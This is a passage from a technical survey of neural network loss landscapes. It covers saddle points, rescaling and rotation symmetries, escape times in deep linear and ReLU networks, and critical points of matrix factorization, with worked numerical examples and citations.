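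Their result groups the critical points into finitely many "branches". On each branch, some neurons split the outgoing weights of the narrow network's neurons, in any shares that add up to the original weights, and the rest are idle. An idle neuron's incoming weights w′ must satisfy the condition from the previous section, ⟨e(x)σ(w′·x)⟩ = 0. The set of solutions depends on the data and has at least one dimension fewer than the space of incoming weights.

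For their example they use an exponential neuron, a·exp(w·x), with two inputs and four training examples:

| Input | Target | Prediction at the critical point | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The critical point is a = 1, w = (−ln 3, 0). For an idle neuron with incoming weights (s, t), the sum in the condition equals ⅔eˢ(cosh t − 1), which is zero only if t = 0. The first weight s can take any value, so the idle neuron need not be a copy of the active one.

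With three neurons, a branch can have one active neuron and two idle ones, two neurons sharing the output and one idle, or all three sharing it. Each branch is two-dimensional, and the branches connect to one another. Every critical point with an idle neuron is a saddle, by the same argument as for the endpoints of the line. These saddles need not be strict. In this example, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue when one neuron produces the whole output, and the loss decreases only through higher-order terms.

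The matrix B at this critical point has one positive and one zero eigenvalue. If two copies of the neuron share its output and one share is negative, the resulting critical points are strict saddles. If both shares are positive, B does not determine whether they are saddles or local minima.

### Minima that disappear as neurons are added

The results so far concern critical points that compute the same function as a narrower network. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2022) follows critical points whose function changes as the network grows. The teacher applies one ReLU neuron to each of its d inputs and adds the results, so the target is the sum of the positive inputs. The student has k ≥ d ReLU neurons. The loss is the expected squared error over standard Gaussian inputs. With Gaussian inputs, each neuron has some inputs at its kink, so the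 finite-data argument above does not apply.

Reordering the student's neurons or the inputs leaves the loss unchanged. Arjevani and Field study spurious minima, which are local minima with a higher loss than the global one. They concentrate on those that stay the same when the first d neurons and the d inputs are reordered in the same way, or when d − 1 of each are. Because of this symmetry, a few numbers describe the whole weight matrix at any d, and Arjevani and Field can expand both the loss and the Hessian eigenvalues for large d.

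In the fully symmetric family, each student neuron's weight on its own input approaches −1 as d grows, while the teacher's is 1. At k = d these points are local minima, and their loss approaches ½ − 1/π ≈ 0.18. At k = d + 1 the corresponding points are saddles with d − 1 downward directions out of d(d + 1), or 99 out of 10,100 for d = 100. The negative curvature is weak, approaching ¼ − (1 + √5)/(4π) ≈ −0.0075 for large d, while the largest curvature grows like d/4.

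The less symmetric family becomes a family of saddles only after two neurons are added. In one version, d − 1 of the neurons nearly match the teacher, and the loss falls in proportion to 1/d. These points are local minima at k = d and k = d + 1, and strict saddles at k = d + 2. The smallest curvature associated with the eventual descent directions is about 0.09 at k = d and 0.023 at k = d + 1. At k = d + 2, Arjevani and Field find an eigenvalue of about −0.12 in the Hessian block for the two added neurons. The smallest eigenvalue of the full Hessian cannot be larger than that of a block, so the full Hessian also has a negative eigenvalue. By symmetry, it has at least d − 2 downward directions.

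Adding neurons barely changes the loss itself. For the second family, the first added neuron lowers the loss's leading term by about 10%, and the second lowers it by about 0.02%. The added neurons help mainly by creating a descent direction at these points.

The theorem covers particular families of spurious minima and a highly symmetric target, though its conclusions still hold under small changes to the target. As d increases, other families appear that two extra neurons may not remove. Earlier experiments found no spurious minima at k = d + 2 for d up to 20, but did find them at k = d + 1.

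### Channels that run to infinity beside the line

Gradient flow that leaves a line of strict saddles may not reach a minimum at finite weights. Martinelli and colleagues found that it often enters a channel parallel to the line, where the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly. Along the channel, two neurons' incoming weights approach each other while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions.

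To see what such a pair computes, write the incoming weights as w ± εΔ, where Δ has length 1, and the outgoing weights as c/2 ± b/(2ε). As ε shrinks with b and c fixed, the pair's output approaches

cσ(w·x) + b(Δ·x) σ′(w·x).

The first term is an ordinary neuron. The second multiplies a linear function of the input by σ′, which acts as a gate. For the softplus activation, log(1 + eᶻ), σ′ is the sigmoid, so the second term is a gated linear unit, which designers also build into networks directly.

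The example with activation 2ᶻ has a simple version of this. One of its zero-loss solutions has outgoing weights of 16 and −16, and another has outgoing weights of 60 and −60 with incoming weights of about −0.46 and −0.93. As the outgoing weights grow toward infinity in magnitude along this curve of solutions, the function approaches 12x(5/8)ˣ⁻¹, which still fits the three targets exactly. The loss is zero all along the curve, whereas in the channels it keeps decreasing.

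In the channels, the loss exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to ε², and the outgoing weights grow like 1/ε. The slope of the loss with respect to these weights therefore falls like ε³, while the largest curvature across the channel grows like 1/ε². Gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable when that curvature exceeds 2/η, so it stalls when ε is roughly proportional to √η. The stalled network looks like it has reached a flat local minimum with finite weights.

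Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks with biases from random starts on five kinds of regression data and found channels under every condition they tried. Channels were more common when the target function was rough, and their final losses were similar to those of minima at finite weights. The numerical solver never converged in a channel. But it also never took 1/ε beyond a few hundred, so for these networks the claim that the minimum lies at infinity rests mainly on extrapolation.

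In a smaller case that they calculated, two neurons without biases, with the error function as activation, fit a one-input target with a steep double step at the center. The loss, a function of four weights, has a segment of local minima with duplicated neurons, of the kind that B predicts, and two channels to infinity. The loss approaches its lowest value along one of the channels, but no finite weights reach it.

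## Rescaling and the saddles at zero weights

ReLU and linear neurons have the rescaling symmetry. If a neuron at a saddle has nonzero weights, rescaling them gives a continuous family of saddles with different curvatures. If all of a neuron's weights are zero, rescaling does nothing, and the gradient with respect to them is zero. The extreme case is the origin, where every weight in the network is zero.

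### Sheets of saddles

If every neuron in a network with m ReLU neurons has some nonzero weight at a critical point, the rescaled versions of that point form an m-dimensional sheet of critical points. The sheet has m dimensions because each neuron has its own rescaling factor.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* how the derivatives change along such a sheet. Rescaling a neuron by c divides the gradient for its incoming weights by c and multiplies the gradient for its outgoing weights by c. The Hessian H becomes DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix containing the factors 1/c and c. By Sylvester's law of inertia, the eigenvalues again keep their signs, but their sizes can change.

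A linear neuron with two inputs and two outputs shows the effect at a saddle. Its output is a(w·x), where w and a are its input and output weight vectors. The input (1, 0) has target (2, 0), the input (0, 1) has target (0, 1), and the loss is half the squared error, summed over both examples. At w = (0, 1) and a = (0, 1), the neuron fits the second example exactly and outputs zero for the first. This point is critical, with a loss of 2. It is a saddle because turning w and a toward the first example, which has the larger target, lowers the loss.

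| Factor c | w | a | Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 3, 2, 0, −1 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.5) | 4.87, 4.25, 0, −0.62 |
| 10 | (0, 10) | (0, 0.1) | 100.04, 100.01, 0, −0.03 |

At c = 10, the walls are much steeper than at c = 1, and the downward direction is nearly flat. The walls limit the step size of gradient descent to about 0.02. At that step size, a small displacement in the downward direction takes about 1,700 steps to grow by a factor of e ≈ 2.7. At c = 1, where the step size can be larger, the same growth takes two steps.

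In a two-layer ReLU network, rescaling can bring the negative curvature at a saddle arbitrarily close to zero but cannot make it arbitrarily negative. Suppose the cost is convex in the prediction and no training input falls on a neuron's kink. Then all negative curvature comes from the matrices F = ⟨e(x) σ′(w·x) xᵀ⟩ of the previous section, one for each neuron. Rescaling changes neither the errors nor which neurons are active, so it leaves each F unchanged. The curvature on the sheet therefore cannot go below −‖F‖, where ‖F‖ is the largest factor by which any of these matrices stretches a vector. In the example, ‖F‖ is 2 and the lowest curvature on the sheet is −1.

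Upward curvature has no such limit, since Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue at a minimum arbitrarily large, provided the Hessian there is not zero. In deep networks, rescaling whole layers can make nearly all the nonzero eigenvalues arbitrarily large. There are at most as many exceptions as weights in the smallest layer, which has 1,280 in the earlier network of 410,880 weights. Dinh and colleagues used these results to argue that the flatness of a minimum cannot by itself explain how well a network performs on new data.

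### A neuron whose weights are all zero

By symmetric criticality, a neuron with w = 0 and a = 0 has zero gradient for its own weights. Adding such a neuron to a narrower network at any critical point therefore gives a critical point of the wider network.

For a linear neuron, the loss near this point changes by a·Fw to second order, with F = ⟨e(x) xᵀ⟩. Flipping the sign of a reverses this change, so the point is a strict saddle if F is not zero. For a ReLU neuron, the loss has no Hessian at w = 0 because of the kink in the ReLU. But flipping the sign of a still reverses the leading change in the loss, so the point is a saddle unless that change is zero for every w.

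The loss ½(ab − 1)² has its saddle at the origin. The Hessian there has zeros on the diagonal and −1 off the diagonal, so the curvature is −1 along a = b and +1 along a = −b. The loss is 0.5 at the origin, about 0.490 at (0.1, 0.1) and about 0.510 at (0.1, −0.1).

### Deeper chains

A chain of L linear neurons with one weight each has the loss

½(w₁w₂…w_L − 1)² = ½ − w₁w₂…w_L + ½(w₁w₂…w_L)².

Near the origin the loss changes in proportion to the product of all L weights, so all derivatives of order less than L are zero there. For L = 2 the Hessian at the origin is nonzero. For L ≥ 3 it is zero, so the saddle is not strict, but the loss still falls where the product is positive and rises where it is negative. *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* restates this result for deep linear networks of any width, where the Hessian at the origin is zero with two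 or more hidden layers.

To see how this slows training, start all the weights at the same small positive value ε. They stay equal under gradient flow, and their common value w obeys

dw/dt = (1 − wᴸ) wᴸ⁻¹ ≈ wᴸ⁻¹.

Integrating the approximate equation from ε to 1 gives escape times of ln(1/ε) for L = 2, about 1/ε for L = 3 and about 1/(2ε²) for L = 4.

| Weights in the chain | Time to double from 0.01 | Escape time from 0.01 | Escape time from 0.001 |
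|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 3,750 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

With a step size of 0.1, each unit of time takes ten gradient steps. In the chain of four weights, the first doubling of the weights takes three quarters of the escape time, so the loss barely moves for most of training and then drops suddenly. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) finds that the escape time depends on the initial scale ε in the same way for linear networks of any fixed width. It is logarithmic in ε with two layers and scales as ε^−(L−2) with L > 2 layers.

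Longer chains also have saddles away from the origin. With three weights, every point (0, 0, c) is critical, and for nonzero c its curvatures are c, −c and 0. Rescaling the neuron between the second and third weights changes c, which moves the point along this axis. The downward curvature grows without limit as |c| increases and shrinks as c approaches 0. At the origin, all three curvatures are zero.

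These other saddles explain why escape time depends more on the number of small layers than on the total depth. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) study networks in which the first r layers start at scale ε and the rest at ordinary scale. The escape time does not depend on ε for r = 1, grows like ln(1/ε) for r = 2 and grows like ε^−(r−2) for larger r. The total depth affects only a constant factor. In the three-weight chain, a start with two small weights is close to a strict saddle (0, 0, c), so escape takes logarithmic time, while a start with one small weight is not close to a saddle.

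Their theorem covers networks with one output, trained with squared-error loss, whose activations are smooth and nearly linear close to zero, such as tanh. The average of target times input must be nonzero, and the escape time is inversely proportional to its norm, Γ = ‖⟨yx⟩‖. Rawal and DeWeese tested the law for r from 1 to 6. For each r, they fitted the constant factor at one value of ε, and the formula closely predicted the escape times at the other values.

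A change of training objective can remove the depth effect. Predictive coding lets the activities of the hidden neurons settle to minimize an energy before it updates the weights. *Only Strict Saddles* proves that in deep linear networks this settled energy has a strict saddle at the origin at every depth. For the three-weight chain, the energy is

½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² / (1 + w₃² + w₂²w₃²),

which has curvature −1 along w₃ at the origin. Unlike the loss, it changes when the weights are rescaled.

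### What gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow can change both |w|² and |a|² for a ReLU neuron, but it keeps their difference constant, as the section on flat directions showed. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) prove this in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* for every hidden neuron in a fully connected network of any depth with ReLU, Leaky ReLU or linear activations. In convolutional networks, where many connections share a weight, they prove it for whole layers.

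Two consecutive linear layers have more conserved quantities. Du and colleagues show that every entry of the symmetric matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant, which gives 210 conserved numbers for 20 hidden neurons. These correspond to the 20 rescalings and 190 hyperbolic rotations counted earlier, while the 190 ordinary rotations add none.

If all the weights start at scale ε, these differences are of order ε² and stay that small after the weights have grown to ordinary size. A network that starts near the origin therefore leaves it with nearly balanced layers. Tanh networks conserve the differences only approximately. Rawal and DeWeese derive the exact rate of drift, which depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z). This expression is zero for ReLU. For tanh it is about −⅔z³ when z is small, so it is negligible near the origin.

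Gradient descent with finite steps also causes drift. One step of size η changes |w|² − |a|² by exactly

η²(|g_w|² − |g_a|²),

where g_w and g_a are the gradients for the incoming and outgoing weights. The term proportional to η disappears because the gradient is perpendicular to the symmetry direction. For ½(ab − 1)², a step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², so with a step size of 0.1 the imbalance shrinks by about 1% per step near the origin.

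In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin and colleagues derived a formula for this drift that also includes weight decay, which makes the initial difference shrink exponentially. They tested it on VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained for 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet with a learning rate of 0.1. The predicted differences between the squared weights of two consecutive layers matched the measured ones almost perfectly.

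### Which starts flow into the origin

Every conserved difference is zero at the origin, so gradient flow can reach the origin only from a balanced start, where the differences are already zero. For ½(ab − 1)², the balanced starts form the lines a = b and a = −b. From any nonzero start on a = b, flow converges to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). On a = −b, the product ab is negative, and flow raises it toward the target of 1 by shrinking both weights toward zero.

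Flow that starts near the second line comes close to the origin and then moves away. For example, a² − b² is 0.0199 at (1, −0.99), so flow from there follows a hyperbola, passes about 0.14 from the origin, and continues to a minimum on ab = 1.

In a chain of L weights, only starts with |w₁| = … = |w_L| and a negative product flow into the origin. They form 2ᴸ⁻¹ rays, which have zero volume in weight space. Lee and colleagues prove that gradient descent avoids strict saddles from almost every start, but their theorem does not cover the origin for L ≥ 3, so this result is needed there. For wider deep linear networks, Jacot and colleagues prove that gradient flow starting from small random weights escapes the origin with probability 1 for up to three layers. For more layers they prove only a probability of at least ½, but conjecture that it is also 1.

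### How deep ReLU networks leave the origin

Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study the way out of the origin when the network is deep and not linear. For small weights the outputs are small, and the loss is approximately a constant plus

L₀(θ) = the sum of G × output over all examples and outputs,

where G holds the derivatives of the cost with respect to the outputs, at zero output. Multiplying all the weights by λ multiplies L₀ by λᴸ in a network with L weight layers. The kinks of ReLU rule out an ordinary Taylor expansion in the weights, but this scaling rule can replace it.

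An escape direction is a weight setting ρ with squared length L at which the gradient of L₀ is −sρ for some positive s. Gradient flow on L₀ that starts at a small multiple λρ moves straight outward, and

dλ/dt = sλᴸ⁻¹.

This is the chain equation multiplied by the speed s, so the escape times from scale ε are the chain's divided by s. (Bantzis and colleagues' formula has an extra factor of L. For L₀ = −ab, that factor would make the weights grow like e²ᵗ, but they grow like eᵗ.) Escape is fastest along the directions with the greatest s, as it is along the most negative Hessian eigenvector at a strict saddle.

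In a deep linear network, Jacot and colleagues show that gradient flow leaves the origin with every weight matrix of rank one, so each layer passes on only one weighted sum of its inputs. Bantzis and colleagues show that in ReLU networks a direction of higher rank can be faster. Their example uses a network with three weight layers and eight equally spaced points on a circle, with G alternating between 1 and −1. The fastest rank-one direction has speed √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, while a direction whose first matrix has rank two has speed ½. Up to sign, the rank-two direction computes ¼max(0, |x₁| − |x₂|), which is nonzero at only two of the eight points. When they trained networks of different widths with the length of the weight vector held fixed, wider networks found the faster direction more often.

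Their main theorem shows that high rank is confined to the early layers of a fastest escape direction. The singular values of a matrix are the sizes of the rank-one pieces that add up to it. In layer ℓ, counted from the input, the share of the total squared singular values that lies outside the largest one is at most

8c / (√ℓ − c), with c = q√(2 ln q) and q = ‖X‖‖G‖/s,

for all layers with ℓ > c². Here ‖X‖ and ‖G‖ are the square roots of the sums of squared entries of the inputs and of G. The same bound applies to the layer's activations and to the relative change that ReLU makes to them, so deep layers are also nearly linear.

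The bound is very loose at realistic depths. In the circle example, q is 16 if s = ½, and the bound falls below 1 only after about 115,000 layers. Even for q = 2, that takes about 450 layers. An intermediate result is much stronger. For q = 16 and 100 layers, it guarantees that in at least 50 layers the largest singular value accounts for at least 89% of the activations' total squared size, but it does not identify which layers these are.

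Bantzis and colleagues also prove that the greatest speed never decreases with depth. They keep only the most useful neuron in the last hidden layer and add layers that pass its output on unchanged. ReLU preserves this output because it is never negative. Deeper networks still do not escape sooner from small weights, because the factor ε^−(L−2) outweighs any gain in speed.

The theorem describes the fastest direction but does not show that gradient flow finds it. Finding it is NP-hard even in shallow networks, so no known method finds it efficiently in the worst case.

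Their MNIST experiments support the low-rank pattern in ordinary training. They trained a network with six weight layers, 1,000 neurons per hidden layer and initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.001. The learning rate was proportional to 1/‖θ‖⁴, which cancels the slowdown factor λᴸ⁻² for L = 6. After the network escaped the first saddle, every weight matrix had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant singular value appeared toward the end of training, after the network left another saddle.

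## Rotation and the saddles of matrix factorization and linear networks

The chains in the previous section have one neuron per layer, so they have no rotation symmetry. With several linear neurons in a layer, a saddle can also occur where the network uses only some of its hidden dimensions. Rotating the hidden layer then gives a continuous set of saddles. Matrix factorization is the simplest case, because a single matrix holds all the weights.

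### Factoring a matrix

Let M be a symmetric n × n matrix with r positive eigenvalues and no negative ones. The task is to find an n × r matrix X with XXᵀ = M by minimizing

L(X) = ¼‖M − XXᵀ‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If R is an r × r orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), then (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so replacing X by XR does not change the loss. Li, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Symmetry, Saddle Points, and Global Optimization Landscape of Nonconvex Matrix Factorization*, used this loss to study how rotation symmetry shapes a landscape.

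The gradient is (XXᵀ − M)X, so at a critical point MX = XXᵀX. Multiplying on the right by Xᵀ gives

M(XXᵀ) = (XXᵀ)².

The right-hand side is symmetric, so M and XXᵀ commute and share a set of eigenvectors. If a shared eigenvector has eigenvalue λ for M and μ for XXᵀ, then λμ = μ², so μ is either λ or 0. A critical X therefore keeps some of M's eigenvectors, with their eigenvalues, and drops the rest. The loss is a quarter of the sum of the squares of the dropped eigenvalues. Any two matrices X with the same XXᵀ differ by an orthogonal factor R, so each choice of eigenvectors to keep gives exactly one orbit.

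### The matrix with eigenvalues 4 and 1

Take M = diag(4, 1) and give X two columns. Call the rows of X p and q, and picture them as two arrows in a plane. The loss is

L = ¼[(|p|² − 4)² + (|q|² − 1)² + 2(p·q)²],

and R turns or reflects both arrows together.

| Eigenvalues kept | Arrows | Loss | Orbit | Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | Lengths 2 and 1, at right angles | 0 | Two circles | 8, 5, 2, 0 |
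| 4 | Length 2, q = 0 | 0.25 | One circle | 8, 3, 0, −1 |
| 1 | p = 0, length 1 | 4 | One circle | 2, 0, −3, −4 |
| None | p = q = 0 | 4.25 | One point | −1, −1, −4, −4 |

In the second row, let p = (2, 0). Moving q to (0, 0.1), at right angles to p, lowers the loss from 0.25 to about 0.245, while moving q to (0.1, 0), along p, raises the loss to about 0.265. The point is therefore a strict saddle, and so is every other point on its circle.

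The stabilizer of a point determines the shape of its orbit. The orthogonal 2 × 2 matrices form two separate circles, the rotations and the reflections. At a minimum the two arrows point in different directions, so only the identity leaves both unchanged, and the orbit is a copy of the whole group, with two circles. When only one arrow is nonzero, reflecting the plane across that arrow also leaves the weights unchanged. Every reflection then has the same effect on the weights as some rotation, so the orbit is a single circle. At the origin the stabilizer is the whole group and the orbit is a single point.

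The origin here is a local maximum, not a saddle. Li and colleagues note the same for a smaller example and attribute it to M having full rank. If M also has a zero eigenvalue, X has a third row t, and the origin is a saddle because moving t away from zero there raises the loss by ¼|t|⁴.

### How much of this follows from symmetry

Li and colleagues derive critical points from their "symmetry principle". Suppose a group of linear transformations g preserves the loss and leaves a point θ₀ unchanged. Differentiating L(gθ) = L(θ) at θ₀ shows that the gradient there is perpendicular to gθ − θ for every g and every θ. If these differences span the whole space, the gradient is zero. Unlike the version of symmetric criticality that Palais proved, the principle does not require the transformations to preserve lengths. It correctly does not apply to Palais's shears, which move points in only one direction.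 For matrix factorization, it shows that the origin is a critical point.

To find the other critical points, Li and colleagues set part of the weights to a value that the group leaves unchanged and then solve for the rest. In the example, they set q = 0 and minimize over p, which gives |p| = 2. This method, as they state it, needs more than the rotation symmetry. A loss containing the term p·q is also unchanged when p and q rotate together, but the gradient of that term in q at q = 0 is p, which is not zero. The method works for matrix factorization because p and q interact only through (p·q)², whose gradient in q is zero at q = 0.

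Rotation symmetry alone guarantees critical points with an unused column. The reflection that flips the sign of the second column leaves X unchanged exactly when that column is zero. By symmetric criticality, the X with the lowest loss among those with a zero second column is therefore a critical point of the full loss. The rule that each choice of eigenvectors gives one orbit, however, comes from the squared error and M.

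In a variant called matrix sensing, the learner sees only random weighted sums of M's entries, and the loss is the squared error on those sums. The rotation symmetry is still exact. Li and colleagues find that, with enough measurements, the minima and the origin remain critical, but the intermediate saddles of the original loss become only approximately critical. The reflection argument still applies, so the new loss has circles of critical points with an unused column, slightly away from the original saddles.

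### Counting the saddle families

If M has r distinct nonzero eigenvalues, there are 2ʳ ways to choose which ones to keep. Keeping all of them gives the minima. If M also has a zero eigenvalue, each of the other 2ʳ − 1 choices gives a family of saddles, so ten distinct nonzero eigenvalues give 1,023 families and twenty give 1,048,575. If M has full rank, keeping none of them gives a local maximum at the origin instead of a saddle.

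The stabilizer determines the dimension of each family. If X keeps s of the r eigenvectors, r − s hidden dimensions are unused, and rotating only those dimensions changes nothing. The family has dimension

r(r − 1)/2 − (r − s)(r − s − 1)/2.

For r = 10, keeping one eigenvector gives a nine-dimensional sphere of saddles, and keeping five gives a 35-dimensional manifold. Li and colleagues give the dimension as s(s − 1)/2, which is too low because it would make the circles in the example isolated points.

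The exponential count requires M to have distinct eigenvalues. For M = diag(1, 1), every nonzero vector in the plane is an eigenvector, and the two circles of saddles become part of a single two-dimensional sheet. The count therefore depends on the data, while the symmetry determines the shape of each family.

At these saddles, each dropped eigenvalue λ contributes a curvature of −λ for every unused hidden dimension and λₖ − λ for every kept eigenvalue λₖ. The latter is downward when λₖ < λ. The saddle with loss 4, which keeps 1 and drops 4, has curvature −4 in the direction that grows the idle column along the missing eigenvector, and 1 − 4 = −3 in the direction that turns the active column toward it.

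### Three regions

Li and colleagues analyze the whole weight space, not just the critical points, by dividing it into regions. The largest eigenvalue of M is λ₁, and the smallest nonzero one is λᵣ.

- **Near rank deficiency.** If the smallest singular value of X is at most ½√λᵣ, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −λᵣ/4 or lower. This region contains all the saddles.
- **Near the minima.** Within a distance of λᵣ/(8√λ₁) of a minimum, the curvature is at least λᵣ/5 in all but at most r(r − 1)/2 directions, the number of independent rotations.
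- **Everywhere else.** The gradient is longer than λᵣ²/(9√λ₁). Very far from the origin, where XXᵀ is more than four times as large as M, it exceeds ¾ of the cube of X's largest singular value.

For diag(4, 1), the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −0.25 or lower wherever the smallest singular value is at most ½. At the point p = (2, 0), q = (0, ½), the lowest eigenvalue is exactly −0.25. Within 1/16 of the minima, the curvature is at least 0.2 in every direction but one. Everywhere else, the gradient is longer than 1/18.

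The exception is necessary because the loss is not convex near a minimum. If every weight at a minimum of the example shrinks by 1%, the curvature in the rotation direction becomes about −0.07. It is negative for the same reason inside the circular gutter of the earlier example. Away from the minima, the guarantees ensure that the gradient and the negative curvature are never both tiny. Several algorithms therefore reach a global minimum from any start in a bounded number of steps. The strictness of the saddles alone implies only that gradient descent eventually avoids them.

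A rectangular matrix needs two factors, XYᵀ, which brings back the rescaling symmetry and its badly conditioned valleys. Li and colleagues suggest adding the penalty (λ/4)‖XᵀX − YᵀY‖², which is unchanged by rotation but not by rescaling. It penalizes the imbalance XᵀX − YᵀY, which gradient flow conserves on the unpenalized loss. For ½(xy − 1)², the penalty leaves only two minima, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). At both, it raises the curvature along the former valley floor from 0 to 4λ.

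### Two layers: every saddle is strict

A two-layer linear network W₂W₁x with squared-error loss is a rectangular factorization fitted to data. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (1989), Baldi and Hornik described all critical points of this loss. Σ, the covariance of the best unrestricted linear model's predictions, plays the role of M. They assumed that Σ has full rank and distinct eigenvalues.

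At each critical point, the network's output is the best linear model's prediction projected onto the span of some of Σ's eigenvectors, at most one per hidden neuron. Keeping the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues gives the global minimum, and every other choice gives saddles. When the targets are the inputs themselves, the global minimum performs principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most.

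With ten inputs, ten outputs and three hidden neurons, there are 120 ways to keep three eigenvectors, 45 to keep two, 10 to keep one and one to keep none. This gives 176 functions, 175 of which belong to saddles. Each function has a continuous family of weights, because inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves the function unchanged.

Baldi and Hornik proved that these points are saddles but did not state that they are strict. A short two-case argument shows that they are strict.

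Suppose first that W₂ sends some hidden direction b to zero. Adding a multiple of b to the output of W₁ does not change the network's output. If W₂ is also changed so that it no longer sends b to zero, the function gains a new product term. With the right sign and relative size, the two changes together lower the loss to second order, unless the errors are uncorrelated with the inputs, which happens only at a global minimum.

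Suppose instead that W₂ uses every hidden dimension but has kept an eigenvector with eigenvalue λⱼ and dropped one with a larger eigenvalue λₖ. Baldi and Hornik tilt the kept eigenvector toward the dropped one by an amount ε, which lowers the loss by

ε²(λₖ − λⱼ)/(1 + ε²).

The loss falls in proportion to ε² along a smooth curve through a critical point, so the Hessian must have a negative eigenvalue.

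In a companion paper, *Linear Learning* (1989), Baldi argued that saddles with lower loss are harder to escape because they offer fewer directions of descent. This tends to be true, but there are exceptions. When all hidden neurons are in use, a saddle has one downward direction for each pair of a kept eigenvalue and a larger dropped one. With two hidden neurons and eigenvalues 10, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, keeping 10 and 1 leaves three downward directions, and the dropped eigenvalues add up to 3.6. Keeping 1.3 and 1.2 leaves only two, although the dropped eigenvalues add up to 12.1.

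### Three or more layers: some saddles have no negative curvature

In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) proved that every local minimum of a deep linear network with squared error is a global minimum, and every other critical point is a saddle. The theorem assumes that there are at least as many inputs as outputs, that the data matrices have full rank, and that Σ has distinct eigenvalues. Every saddle has a negative Hessian eigenvalue if the network has one hidden layer, but some saddles of deeper networks have none.

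In the proof, Kawaguchi sets every weight matrix except the last to zero and states that the Hessian is then zero for any value of the last. That is correct for four or more matrices. With three, the last matrix must also be zero, since the three-weight chain at (0, 0, c) has curvatures c and −c.

Fitting diag(4, 1) with a product of three 2 × 2 matrices shows which saddles lose their negative curvature. The loss is ½‖W₃W₂W₁ − diag(4, 1)‖², and 1.59 stands for the cube root of 4.

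| W₁ and W₃ | W₂ | Function | Loss | Lowest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.5 | 0 |
| diag(1.59, 0) | diag(1.59, 0) | diag(4, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| diag(1.59, 0) | diag(1.59, 1) | diag(4, 0) | 0.5 | −1 |
| diag(0, 1) | diag(0, 1) | diag(0, 1) | 8 | −3 |

In the second row, the part of the network that should learn the eigenvalue 1 is a chain of three zero weights, so the loss falls only at third order. Setting the middle weight to 1, as in the third row, leaves the function unchanged but creates negative curvature. In the last row, the network has learned the smaller eigenvalue first. Tilting the first and last matrices toward the direction of the larger one lowers the loss at second order, so this saddle also has negative curvature.

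*The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) classifies every critical point as a global minimum, a strict saddle or a non-strict saddle by the ranks of partial products of the weight matrices. A saddle can be non-strict only if the network computes the best possible fit for its rank, which means keeping the largest eigenvalues. Non-strict saddles therefore occur at only as many loss values as the narrowest layer has neurons, counting the input and output layers. In the example, these values are 8.5 and 0.5. Strict saddles also occur at these values, as the third row shows, so you cannot tell from the loss alone which kind of saddle training is near.

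Achour and colleagues trained linear networks with five weight matrices on random data, starting each run near a strict or non-strict saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. They used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Runs that began near strict saddles escaped quickly, but most that began near non-strict ones stayed on a long plateau, where the saddle could be mistaken for a minimum.

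Linear networks can also be free of bad local minima under losses other than squared error. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) proves that if every critical point of a loss on the overall matrix W is a global minimum, then writing W as a product of layers adds only saddles, provided every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. The paper also shows that small departures from linearity can create local minima that are not global, so this guarantee can fail for networks that are only nearly linear.

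### Where the symmetry survives

An activation function that acts on each neuron separately breaks the rotation symmetry, because applying it before a rotation gives a different result from applying it after. ReLU turns the hidden values (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a 45° rotation then gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. ReLU networks keep only an approximate rotation symmetry, which Kühn and Rosenow measured.

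Some activations do preserve rotation symmetry. Zhao and colleagues describe radial activations, common in equivariant networks, which multiply the whole vector of hidden values by a number that depends only on the vector's length.

In current language models, the exact symmetry holds wherever two weight matrices multiply with no activation between them. One example is the low-rank adapter, which fine-tunes a large model by adding a product BA of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. Inserting an invertible matrix G and its inverse between B and A leaves the product unchanged, so an adapter of rank 16 has 256 symmetry dimensions. A = B = 0 is a critical point for every task, so at least one of the two factors must be nonzero at initialization.

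Attention heads also contain such products, but rotary position encoding reduces the query–key symmetry from k² dimensions to k. The encoding rotates k/2 separate planes, each at its own frequency. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives the remaining symmetry, which is an independent rotation and scaling of each plane. If m planes shared a frequency, the symmetry on those planes would grow to all invertible m × m complex matrices.

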